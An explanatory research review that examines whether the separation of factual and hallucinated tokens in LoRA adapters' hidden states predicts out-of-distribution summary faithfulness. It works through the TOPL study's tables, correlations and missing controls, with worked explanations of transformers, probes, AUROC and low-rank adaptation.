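# Does separability of hidden states between factual and hallucinated tokens predict out-of-distribution generalisation after fine-tuning?

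## Hidden states, probes and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. When these models summarise documents, answer questions or translate, they sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements that are false or that the source document does not support. Developers can reduce hallucination by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The improvement often shrinks on kinds of text that the examples did not cover.

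A fine-tuned model's hidden states may help predict how well it will handle unfamiliar text. Hidden states are lists of numbers that the model computes for each token, and they may differ systematically between correct and wrong tokens. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) measured that difference for four training methods in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*. The method that best separated correct from wrong tokens also produced the most faithful summaries of unfamiliar documents. The researchers suggested that weak separation leaves a model dependent on misleading cues, but they do not claim a strict causal relation.

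### One token's path through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. To process the last word of the sentence "The council approved the bridge in November", a transformer first looks up a vector for "November", assuming that the word is a single token, in a table that has one entry per token of the model's vocabulary. This vector is a list of numbers, several thousand in a mid-sized model. It then passes through a stack of layers, 36 in Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Huang and colleagues trained.

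Each layer changes the vector twice, by addition. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe both steps. The attention block compares the vector with those at earlier positions, gives each position a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. This is how the vector for "November" comes to reflect that the month dates an approval, and, if a source document stands earlier in the text, which month the document gives. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on one position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the whole layer as one sum:

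hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention update + MLP update

A *hidden state* is the vector for one token at one layer. A *module* is one weight matrix inside a layer. Attention has four kinds of module. The query and key matrices determine how much a token attends to each earlier position, and the value and output matrices determine what information it receives from those positions. The MLP has two modules, or three in many recent models.

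After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The model draws the next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "November" depends on that word and everything before it. The model predicts "November" from the hidden state at the preceding word, "in". A score computed at "November" therefore evaluates a word that is already in the text. Detecting a wrong word and avoiding it use hidden states at different positions, which is one reason why success at detection may not carry over to generation.

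Hidden states in a model's middle layers can hold information that its output step, the unembedding matrix, cannot yet extract. Lombardo and colleagues trained a simple linear correction for each layer to predict the token that the model would finally rank highest. Even in the earliest layers, the top prediction was correct at about 20% of positions, from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. The unembedding matrix applied directly to the same hidden states recovered almost nothing until near the last layer.

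### Labels for single tokens

Suppose a source document says that a council approved a bridge in November, and a model summarises it as "The council approved the bridge in October." A label for the whole summary could show only that it contains an error. Token-level labels mark "October" as *hallucinated* and the other six words as *factual*. Huang and colleagues use this same substitution of months to illustrate their training data, which they took from FAVA, a collection of model-written summaries with deliberately inserted errors. FAVA records the position of every inserted error, so labelling the tokens takes almost no extra work.

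Naturally occurring errors are harder to label than planted ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model with web search to pick out the names, dates and citations in long answers and check each one. Every token in a phrase then received that phrase's label. A human annotator agreed with the labels in 84% of 50 cases. In a separate test with planted errors, the procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered phrases. Phrase labels are also coarse. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is false, but every token counts as hallucinated. These labelling errors limit how much separation can be measured, because even a perfect detector would disagree with some of the labels.

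### Probes and AUROC

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. The usual kind is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, w · h is the sum of their entrywise products, b is a single number, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w can be seen as a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until p is high for factual tokens and low for hallucinated ones (or the reverse, as in the work of Obeso and colleagues). A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state in a simple form, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information when writing.

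The standard measure of success is the *AUROC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) defines it as the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half.

AUROC is the share of pairs of one factual and one hallucinated token in which the factual token scores higher. Suppose a probe gives three factual tokens the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two hallucinated tokens the scores 0.6 and 0.2. There are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. The tokens at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than both hallucinated tokens, which gives four correctly ordered pairs. The token at 0.4 scores higher than the one at 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.6, which adds one more. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

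AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy also depends on the cut-off. The same probe classifies three of the five tokens correctly with a cut-off of 0.5 and four with a cut-off of 0.3. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when one class is larger. About 67% of the labelled tokens in the original training data of Huang and colleagues are factual, so a rule that called every token factual would be right about two times out of three. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because every pair would be tied.

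How far apart must two groups be for a given AUROC? There is an exact answer if the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same standard deviation s. Let the average factual score be m₁ and the average hallucinated score m₀. Draw one token from each group and subtract the hallucinated score from the factual one. The difference again follows a bell curve, with mean m₁ − m₀ and standard deviation s√2, and the pair is in the right order whenever the difference is positive. Hence

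AUROC = Φ(D/√2), with D = (m₁ − m₀)/s

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. D is the distance between the two averages, counted in within-class standard deviations.

| Distance D | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 2.83 | 0.98 |

Groups whose averages lie one standard deviation apart therefore still overlap heavily, and about one pair in four comes out in the wrong order. Ushio and colleagues prove that the formula also holds for whole vectors if both classes have the same covariance, meaning that the entries have the same variances and correlations in each class. D then becomes the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to gaps along directions in which the classes vary little. Under these assumptions, the formula gives the highest AUROC any score can reach, and a linear score reaches it, so a more complex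 classifier could not improve on a linear probe. Real hidden states need not be Gaussian, so the table is only a rough guide to what an AUROC means for them.

### Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter

Fine-tuning could adjust every weight in a model, but for models with billions of weights that takes a great deal of memory. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper way. It freezes a module's weight matrix W and learns a small correction beside it. Where the original module turned its input h into Wh, the adapted one computes

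h′ = Wh + (α/r) BAh

The matrix A turns h into r numbers, where r is the *rank*, and B turns those numbers into a vector the size of the module's output. The constant α is fixed and sets the scaling. Huang and colleagues used r = 4 and α = 8, which makes the scaling factor 2. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, A and B at rank 4 have 32,768 entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in W.

*Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) describes A as extracting features from the input and B as using them to create the desired output. At rank 4, each of A's four rows is multiplied by h to give one number, which sets how much of the matching column of B enters the output. A row of A therefore has the same form as the weights w of a linear probe, so one can test how well the A of a finished adapter separates factual from hallucinated tokens, even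 if the training never involved that distinction.

Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the model is initially identical to the pretrained one, as *AILoRA* (2025) explains. If both A and B started at zero, the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, would stay at zero and neither matrix would change, according to *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024). Because A starts out random, it projects its input onto random directions even before training, and any separation along these directions is a baseline for the trained A. After training, one can permanently add the scaled product BA to W, and the model then runs with no extra computation, as *BaLoRA* (2026) notes.

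LoRA fixes which weights may change. The training objective is chosen separately and determines how they change. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) raises the probability of each token in a reference text, given the tokens before it. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

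For the bridge summary, SFT could train the model on the November version alone, while DPO could use the November version as the preferred response and the October version as the rejected one. Neither uses a label that marks the month as the faulty token. Huang and colleagues' method, Token-Level Off-Policy Labeling (TOPL), uses such labels to train a LoRA adapter to classify tokens as factual or hallucinated, and then generates text with the adapted model.

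### Distribution shift and two meanings of generalisation

Test data are *in-distribution* when they are of the same kind as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when they are of a different kind. This difference is called a *distribution shift*. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the in-distribution test uses held-out summaries from FAVA, and the OOD test uses 11 datasets from another collection, AggreFact.

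Shifts hurt performance when a model relies on a *spurious correlation*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Suppose whoever planted the errors in a training set usually altered months, so that month names make up 90% of the hallucinated tokens and 10% of the factual ones. A classifier that ignored the source document and labelled only month names as hallucinated would reach an AUROC of 0.90 on this data. On a collection where month names make up 10% of both groups, the same classifier's AUROC would fall to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Testing on held-out examples from the original set would not reveal the problem, because they contain the same correlation.

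In this field, "generalisation" can refer to two outcomes that are easy to confuse. One is whether a *probe* still works on new data. Researchers test this by running the probe on a new kind of labelled text and recomputing the AUROC. Obeso and colleagues did this with probes for false names and dates. Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short answers to trivia questions, but probes trained on short answers did worse on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

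The other outcome is whether the *fine-tuned model* writes more faithfully on new data. This test doesn't use a probe. Huang and colleagues had each model summarise up to 300 documents from each of the 11 AggreFact datasets. A separate fact-checking model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, then rated every sentence against its source document on a scale from 0 to 1. The OOD factuality score is the average rating across the datasets.

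Either outcome can occur without the other. A linear probe doesn't change the language model's weights, so it could flag the false "October" in every collection of documents while the model kept writing "October" just as often. A model might also become more faithful by making fewer specific claims, without any change in how well its hidden states separate true months from false ones. Huang and colleagues propose a link from separation in the hidden states to the faithfulness of the model's own writing. A probe that still works on new data is evidence for that link only if there is some further reason to think that the model's writing depends on the distinction the probe detects.

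## The comparison of four training methods

Token-Level Off-Policy Labeling (TOPL) grew out of a tool for finding errors in image captions. In *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a reward model, a model that grades another model's output, to label every token of a text about an image. Fu (2025) described a side effect of this training in a Bluesky post. Replacing the part of the trained grader that produces labels with the original part that predicts the next token gave an ordinary vision-language model that was better than before. TOPL trains models specifically to get this improvement. Deqing Fu and Robin Jia worked on both projects.

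"Off-policy" means that the training text was not written by the model being trained. SFT and DPO usually work this way too. Off-policy training avoids the extra work of "on-policy" training, in which the model has to keep writing new answers for a grader to score. But if the reference summary has "November" at some position, SFT on that summary lowers the probability of every other continuation there, including equally faithful wordings. TOPL trains the model only to tell which tokens in a given text are right, not to produce the reference tokens, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this gives a less noisy training signal.

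### Wikipedia passages with planted errors

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, built the FAVA dataset to train a model that finds and corrects factual errors. They sampled Wikipedia passages and had ChatGPT rewrite each one in a randomly chosen genre, such as a blog article or a tweet. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserted errors one type at a time and tagged every change. The six types of error are: a wrong entity (such as a name or date), a wrong relation between entities, a sentence that contradicts the evidence, an invented thing, an opinion, and a detail that no retrieved source supports or contradicts. The dataset has 35,074 examples. About 30,000 come from Wikipedia passages and average 3.1 errors each, and 5,000 come from question-and-answer pairs and average 1.4.

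A typical error in FAVA is longer than a single wrong word, such as the month in "The council approved the bridge in October". Huang and colleagues trained on 2.91 million labelled tokens, of which 32.8%, or about 950,000, were hallucinated. All of FAVA contains roughly 100,000 inserted errors, so the errors average at least nine hallucinated tokens each, and many must be whole phrases or sentences.

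The mix of errors also differs from what language models produce on their own. In FAVA the six types are about equally common. When Mishra and colleagues had students annotate real answers from three language models, wrong entities alone made up 48.3% of the errors. Some planted errors are also easy to spot without the source document, so a model can get some of the training labels right without comparing the text with anything. For example, their article includes the opinion "Lionel Messi is the best soccer player in the world", which a classifier could flag for its tone.

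### From token classifier to text generator

Huang and colleagues trained TOPL on Qwen3-8B with LoRA adapters in the first 30 of the model's 36 layers. They gave the model a source document followed by a passage with planted errors, and took the hidden state of each passage token at an intermediate layer. They rescaled these hidden states with the model's final normalisation step, then passed them to a small classification head, which works like a probe and returns the probability p that a token is factual.

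The training objective is binary cross-entropy. For each token it is

loss = −log p if the token is factual, and −log(1 − p) if it is hallucinated

If the head gives the planted "October" in the bridge summary a 0.9 chance of being factual, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.30, compared with about 0.11 if the head gives it a 0.1 chance. Training adjusts the head and the adapters to lower the loss over all passage tokens.

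Unlike ordinary probe training, TOPL also changes the hidden states, because the adapters are in the layers that compute them. Training can therefore separate factual and hallucinated tokens whose hidden states overlap in the pretrained model.

For generation, Huang and colleagues discard the head and the normalisation step before it, merge the adapters into the model and reconnect the original output step. A token then passes through 30 altered layers, six unaltered ones and the original unembedding matrix. Training never rewarded the model for predicting a good next token, so it is not obvious that this procedure should improve the model's writing. Huang and colleagues explain the improvement by treating A as an error detector and B as a set of directions that push the hidden state towards or away from factual text.

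### The test and the competing methods

LoRA-A scores are available for TOPL and three of the competing methods, SFT, DPO and Sequence-Level Off-Policy Labeling (SOPL). SFT and DPO learn from whole texts, as described earlier. SOPL is a version of TOPL that Huang and colleagues designed as a control. It also trains a classifier, but gives each passage a single label, 0 if it contains planted errors and 1 if it is the unaltered original. In the bridge example, the label would mark the October version as containing an error without identifying the wrong word. If SOPL had done as well as TOPL, labels for single tokens would have been unnecessary.

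All four methods used FAVA as training data and the same LoRA rank, and each fine-tuned model then wrote up to 3,300 summaries for the OOD test. If Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rated every sentence exactly 0 or 1, an OOD factuality score of 0.85 would mean that, on average, the document supported 85% of a summary's sentences.

The LoRA-A score comes from a separate measurement. For each adapted module, Huang and colleagues projected the hidden states of labelled tokens with the trained matrix A and computed how well the result separated factual from hallucinated tokens. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

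| Training method | LoRA-A score (AUROC) | OOD factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| SOPL | 0.606 ± 0.065 | 0.843 |
| DPO | 0.603 ± 0.059 | 0.847 |
| SFT | 0.627 ± 0.067 | 0.853 |
| TOPL | 0.754 ± 0.157 | 0.871 |

TOPL ranks first in both columns. By the bell-curve formula, its LoRA-A score corresponds to a distance of nearly one standard deviation between the average factual and the average hallucinated token, compared with 0.37 to 0.46 standard deviations for the other methods. This conversion is rough because each LoRA-A score is an average over many modules.

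The spread of TOPL's score is more than twice as large as that of the others, apparently because its separation varies across layers. In Huang and colleagues' heatmaps, which show the AUROC for each module in each layer, TOPL's separation is weak in the early layers and grows stronger through the middle and later ones. Separation is much weaker with SFT, DPO and SOPL. Huang and colleagues suggest that early layers are still processing low-level features of the text, and that only later layers process something as abstract as factuality. TOPL's average of 0.754 therefore combines some modules that hardly separate the tokens with others that separate them very well.

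The averages cover slightly different layers because TOPL's adapters stop after layer 30, whereas those of SFT, DPO and SOPL run through all 36. This could lower the other three methods' averages if the last six layers separate tokens badly, but it can't explain the gap. Even if SFT scored only 0.5 in each of those six layers, its average over the first 30 would be only about 0.65.

A larger difference is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Huang and colleagues used 0.0001 for SFT and SOPL but 0.0000005 for DPO, which is 200 times smaller. DPO's matrix A may have moved very little from its random starting values. If so, its low LoRA-A score is weak evidence about what DPO learns.

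### How strong is the correlation?

Huang and colleagues conclude that methods with stronger separation tend to generalise better, and call the LoRA-A score a "useful representation-level indicator". For the four methods in the table, Pearson's r between separation and generalisation is 0.98. An r of 1 means that all points lie on a rising straight line, and an r of about 0 means that there is no linear relation.

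That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because TOPL produces nearly all of it. The LoRA-A scores of SFT, DPO and SOPL lie within 0.025 of each other, and TOPL's is 0.127 above the highest of them. Any line fitted to three clustered points and one distant point has to pass close to the distant one. If the OOD scores of the three clustered methods are reassigned so that better separation goes with worse factuality, r for all four methods is still 0.89.

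Without TOPL, r is 0.88, but with only three points, unrelated scores would give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in three. The order of the methods is also weak evidence. DPO has slightly weaker separation than SOPL and slightly better factuality, so the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours. Four of the 24 possible orders agree at least this well, so unrelated rankings would do so one time in six. The same method comes first on both measures, which would happen by chance one time in four.

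TOPL's high LoRA-A score is also unsurprising, because TOPL trains its adapters to separate factual from hallucinated tokens and the score measures how well they do this. The other three methods don't use token labels. TOPL would probably have come first on this measure even if its summaries had been no more faithful than the base model's. So the table mostly compares one method that trains for separation with three that don't, and those methods differ in several other ways that could explain the better summaries. Testing whether separation itself predicts generalisation would require several methods or training runs that all use token labels but end up with different amounts of separation.

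The differences in factuality seem real but are not large. Averaged over repeated runs on Qwen3-8B, TOPL scores 0.873 with a spread of 0.009, and SFT scores 0.851 with a spread of 0.004. These averages differ slightly from the figures in the four-method table (0.871 and 0.853), perhaps because that table reports single runs, but the order of the four methods is the same. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scores 0.842, so TOPL improves on it by about 0.031 and SFT by 0.009. DPO and SOPL hardly improve on it.

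### Three baselines without a LoRA-A score

Huang and colleagues tested three further methods, all of which use information about single tokens. One is TLDR, which they adapted from images to summaries. Token-level DPO is a variant of DPO that limits the model's drift from its starting point token by token. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of tokens marked as bad, so it uses the same kind of label as TOPL but applies it directly to the model's predictions. The OOD factuality scores for all seven methods, averaged over runs where there were several, are as follows:

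| Training method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPL | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.840 | 0.858 |
| TLDR | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.830 | 0.844 |
| SFT | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.822 | 0.843 |
| DPO | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.812 | 0.839 |
| SOPL | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.816 | 0.825 |
| Token-level DPO | 0.806 | 0.854 | 0.789 | 0.816 |
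| No fine-tuning | 0.842 | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.819 |

The four-method table leaves out several methods, of which TLDR is the most informative. Like TOPL, TLDR trains a model to classify tokens and then uses that model to generate text. The main difference is that TLDR puts adapters in every layer, while TOPL puts none in the last few. On Qwen3-8B, TLDR scores 0.853, about the same as SFT. Its results vary more between runs, with a spread of 0.013, so its range overlaps slightly with TOPL's.

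Huang and colleagues report no LoRA-A score for TLDR. Since TLDR learns from token labels, its matrix A should separate the tokens well. If its score equalled TOPL's 0.754, adding TLDR to the four methods would lower r from 0.98 to 0.77, and only one of the two methods with equal separation would clearly generalise better than SFT. If its score were instead close to SFT's 0.627, r would stay at about 0.97, and the case for the link would be much stronger, because a method trained on token labels would have gained neither separation nor factuality. Huang and colleagues could settle which case holds by measuring the score on adapters they have already trained.

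The separation scores for token-level DPO and unlikelihood training are missing too. On Qwen3-8B, both methods lead to lower factuality than no fine-tuning, at 0.806 and 0.837. If their adapters separate tokens about as well as those of SFT and DPO, then methods with nearly equal separation differ by as much as 0.045 in factuality, about twice TOPL's lead over SFT, and the LoRA-A score would not account for most of the difference in generalisation between methods. If their adapters separate tokens much less well than SFT's, the two methods would support the link between separation and generalisation.

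The averages over the three models give more support to the idea that learning to classify tokens helps. TOPL comes first and TLDR second, although TLDR's lead over unlikelihood training and SFT is very small. SOPL, which trains a classifier without token labels, is far behind and barely improves on the base models. So token labels matter when the training task is classification, but they are not enough by themselves, since token-level DPO has the lowest average of all.

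### Results on Llama and Gemma

LoRA-A scores can't be compared with factuality for Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-3-4B, as they are in the Qwen table, because there are no scores for these two models. Both would have been useful tests, since TOPL's results on them are less uniform.

Unlikelihood training does best on Llama, scoring 0.866 against 0.862 for TOPL. The difference is small but several times the spread between runs, which is below 0.001 for both methods. SFT and DPO also come close to TOPL, at 0.856 each. Every method except SOPL raises Llama's score by at least 0.04 over the base model, so TOPL's 0.006 lead over SFT and DPO is small compared with the gain they share. If TOPL's adapters improve on SFT's token separation by as much on Llama as on Qwen, the same difference in separation would accompany a much smaller difference in factuality on Llama.

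The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar text is clearer for Gemma. On held-out FAVA passages, DPO scores highest at 0.848, and SFT (0.837) also beats TOPL (0.812). On the AggreFact documents, TOPL scores highest at 0.840, SFT scores 0.822, and DPO falls to sixth of the seven methods. One would expect this pattern if SFT and DPO had fitted the model to little beyond FAVA's rewritten Wikipedia passages, while TOPL had taught it something more general.

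On Qwen, by contrast, TOPL is also best in-distribution, scoring 0.869 against 0.849 for DPO and 0.843 for SFT. The four-method table therefore can't show whether strong separation goes with generalisation in particular or with more factual writing everywhere. Gemma could help to answer that, since a method's in-distribution and out-of-distribution results differ there. If TOPL had the highest LoRA-A score on Gemma despite its mediocre in-distribution result, that would be better evidence for the proposed link than anything in the Qwen results.

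The methods can be compared by how they rank on each kind of data. The difference between a method's in-distribution and OOD scores doesn't show how much performance it loses, because the documents differ in difficulty. Many scores are higher on AggreFact than on FAVA. SFT on Qwen, for instance, scores 0.843 on FAVA and 0.851 on AggreFact.

### Summary length and the way of scoring

A model can raise its factuality score by writing less, because a summary that states only one obvious fact will usually get a high rating. Huang and colleagues checked for this by counting sentences in the OOD summaries. On Qwen and Llama, models trained with TOPL often wrote shorter summaries than models trained with SFT, so some of TOPL's advantage may come from writing less. On Gemma, the TOPL model wrote slightly more than the SFT model, 4.64 sentences on average against 4.48, and still scored higher. The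 untrained Gemma wrote only 3.46 sentences on average and had the lowest score of the three.

The comparison with the base models is more reassuring than the one with SFT. On Qwen and Gemma, TOPL made the summaries both longer and more factual than the base model's, so brevity can't explain the improvement. But the number of sentences is a crude measure of content. A sentence that says "last year" instead of "in November" counts the same and is easier to support. Huang and colleagues didn't report how many separate claims the summaries make or how much of each document they cover.

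As a second check, Huang and colleagues had the fact-checking model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, rate 300 summaries as single texts instead of averaging its ratings of their sentences. Averaging is lenient because several correct sentences can make up for a false one. A summary with four sentences rated 1 and one rated 0 averages 0.8, although it will mislead a reader who relies on all of it. The whole-summary ratings were mostly a little lower than the sentence averages, but they ranked the summaries similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical order.

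They then compared some of the training methods using ratings of whole summaries. TOPL did best on the AggreFact documents with all three models and on FAVA passages with Qwen and Llama, so its lead probably doesn't depend on averaging over sentences. But the same fact-checking model produced all the ratings, so both ways of scoring could share an error. If that model gives higher ratings to a certain style of writing, and TOPL moves summaries towards that style, both scores would rise. Human ratings of a sample of the summaries would help check this, but Huang and colleagues report none.

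### Machine translation

The translation experiment avoids several of these problems because it uses different training data and a different judge. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MLQE-PE, a collection of translations with quality labels on individual words. The four language pairs were English to German, English to Chinese, Romanian to English and Estonian to English. For the OOD test, the model translated texts from another collection, FLORES-Plus, in the same language pairs. They scored the results with XCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

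| Training method | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| TOPL | 0.895 | 0.930 |
| TLDR | 0.886 | 0.923 |
| SFT | 0.884 | 0.919 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.861 | 0.897 |

TOPL also comes first in translation, so its success with summaries doesn't seem to depend on FAVA's planted errors or on Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. TLDR comes second, which is a little more evidence in favour of training on token classification. TOPL's lead over SFT is about the same in-distribution (0.010) and out of distribution (0.011), and all four methods rank the same in both columns, so TOPL looks somewhat better in general rather than especially good on unfamiliar text. These adapters have no LoRA-A scores, so the experiment supports TOPL as a training method but doesn't test whether separation predicts its success.

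### Replication

Huang and colleagues published the study on July 20, 2026 and revised it in October. A day after publication, the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, listed no models, datasets or demonstrations, and the only comment came from one of the paper's authors. The October version does not link to any code. No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The evidence for a relation between LoRA-A scores and OOD factuality therefore comes from four methods, one model and one research group. Anyone who has the adapters could calculate the missing scores with little new training, but other researchers would first have to repeat the training for all seven methods.

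## What the LoRA-A score measures

"Separability of hidden states" can refer to three different measurements of how well hidden states distinguish factual tokens in summaries from hallucinated ones, such as a planted "October" where the source has "November". The first uses a probe trained on the pretrained model's hidden states. The probe can use any direction in the space, so its AUROC shows how well the model already distinguishes the two kinds of token. The second uses a probe trained after fine-tuning, when the adapters have changed the hidden states, so its AUROC also includes any separation that training added. The third multiplies each hidden state by an adapter's trained matrix A and uses only the four resulting numbers. Huang and colleagues report only the third measurement, the LoRA-A score.

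A LoRA-A score is a lower bound on the score that an unrestricted linear probe could reach on the same hidden states, but it gives no upper bound. Let u be the weights of a linear probe on the four numbers in Ah. The probe's output is u · (Ah), which equals (Aᵀu) · h, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns swapped. An unrestricted linear probe could therefore produce the same output by using Aᵀu as its weights. TOPL's average of 0.754 implies that the best unrestricted linear probes would average at least 0.754. For SFT, they would average at least 0.627, but their average could be 0.63 or 0.99.

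A is still worth examining because the adapter's correction depends only on the four numbers. If they are the same for "October" and "November", the adapter can't treat the two differently at that point. But the frozen matrix W still receives the whole input, and the rest of the model can use information that A discards, so a low LoRA-A score is evidence about the adapter rather than about everything the model represents.

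### Separability that training creates

Fine-tuning can make hidden states almost perfectly separable, but this separation is easy to misread. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models (1.4 to 9 billion parameters), one on correct answers to a set of questions and the other on plausible but wrong answers. Zolfaghari then averaged the hidden states over each text and trained linear probes to tell the two conditions apart. Before fine-tuning, the AUROC at each model's best layer was between 0.72 and 0.84. Afterwards, four models reached 1.000 within their first three layers, and the fifth reached 0.9997.

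The two classes in this experiment are hidden states from two copies of the model, one trained on correct answers and the other on wrong answers, rather than true and false statements inside one model. A probe can therefore succeed by recognising which copy produced a hidden state. Before fine-tuning there was only one model, so the probe had to rely on differences between the texts.

Zolfaghari tested this explanation by training two more copies on random subsets of data that had nothing to do with the distinction between correct and wrong answers. Probes distinguished these copies with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards, so near-perfect separation clearly doesn't require a difference in truthfulness. The direction that separated them was nearly perpendicular to the one separating the "correct" and "wrong" copies, so the two signals are probably not identical.

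Rewording the questions lowered the AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59, which suggests that the original direction depended heavily on phrasing. But this result is hard to interpret because the adapters in that test may have had different settings from those in the main experiment.

If Huang and colleagues passed both classes of token through the same model, as seems likely, the LoRA-A score doesn't have the same flaw. But as before, separability after fine-tuning may be a product of the training. TOPL trains for separation directly, so only an unrestricted probe on the pretrained model could show how well Qwen3-8B distinguished the tokens beforehand.

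### What four random directions keep

The LoRA-A score can be near 0.6 even when an unrestricted probe separates the hidden states almost perfectly. For example, if each class's hidden states are normally distributed in 4,096 dimensions with the same variance in every direction, and the class means are 10 standard deviations apart, the best linear probe has an AUROC of Φ(10/√2), which is within one part in a trillion of 1.

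Now project these hidden states with a random A that has four perpendicular rows of length 1. The squared components of a row along 4,096 perpendicular directions add up to 1, and no direction is favoured, so on average a row keeps 1/4096 of the squared distance between the classes. Four rows keep 4/4096. Within each class, the standard deviation along each row is still 1. Hence

squared distance after projection = 10² × 4/4096 ≈ 0.098

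distance after projection ≈ 0.31

AUROC ≈ Φ(0.31/√2) ≈ 0.59

The scores of SFT, DPO and SOPL are only slightly higher than this.

Real hidden states are not so uniform, and the result depends strongly on how they vary. In each row of this table, the classes start 10 standard deviations apart along the direction that separates them, so the AUROC before projection is practically 1:

| How the hidden states vary within a class | Distance after random projection | AUROC after projection |
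|---|---|---|
| Equally in all 4,096 directions | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Equally in 100 directions, which include the class difference, and not at all in the others | 2 | 0.92 |
| Ten times less along the class difference than in every other direction | 0.03 | 0.51 |

Measurements suggest that hidden states often vary mostly along relatively few directions. Zolfaghari estimated their effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation. It ranged from 94 to 234 across the layers of Gemma-2-9B and dropped to about 1.06 in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. These estimates are for hidden states averaged over whole texts from two fine-tuned copies, and hidden states for single tokens may vary in more directions.

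The baseline for Qwen3-8B therefore has to be measured by drawing an untrained A, projecting the same hidden states with it and computing the AUROC. Huang and colleagues don't report this control. If an untrained A scored about 0.6, the scores of SFT, DPO and SOPL would be almost no evidence of what those methods had learned. If it scored 0.5, all three methods would have learned some separation.

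### How far does A move from its random start?

DPO's tiny learning rate may have kept its A close to the random start, and the A matrices of SFT and SOPL may not have moved far either. This is an inference, since Huang and colleagues don't report how much A changed, but a rough calculation makes it plausible for DPO. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) gives the formula for training with Adam, a common optimiser:

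A after training = initial A − learning rate × sum of the normalised gradients

If training used Adam, each step would usually change an entry of A by no more than about the learning rate, so the total change would be at most about the learning rate times the number of steps. With the batch sizes that Huang and colleagues list, DPO would need about 1,100 steps for one pass through FAVA. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, an entry could move by at most about 0.00055, or about 3.5% of its typical starting size of about 0.016. That starting size comes from the standard scaling given in *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liao and Yu, 2026). The same calculation for SFT allows a change of more than three times the starting size. Both figures assume a single pass and steps that all point the same way, so the real movement was probably smaller unless training made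 several passes.

But even a small change to A could affect the score. A random row of A overlaps very little with the class difference, so a small shift exactly in that direction can increase the overlap a lot. In the uniform example, shifting every row by 3.5% of its length in that direction would raise the AUROC from 0.59 to about 0.71. DPO's low learning rate is therefore a reason to measure an untrained A, but it doesn't prove that the trained A is equivalent.

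Other research also suggests that ordinary fine-tuning changes the A matrix only slightly. Zhu and colleagues trained adapters for RoBERTa, a small language model, with different random starts and on different tasks. The trained A matrices were similar when they had started from the same random numbers, even if the tasks differed, and dissimilar when they had not, even on the same task. The B matrices depended on the task instead. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, found the same dependence on the random start in LLaMA2-7B. They also found that B accounted for nearly all the change in direction between the matrices near the beginning of training and those at the end. Yin, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2025), in *IPA*, trained adapters for 27 tasks from one shared start, and every A stayed close to it.

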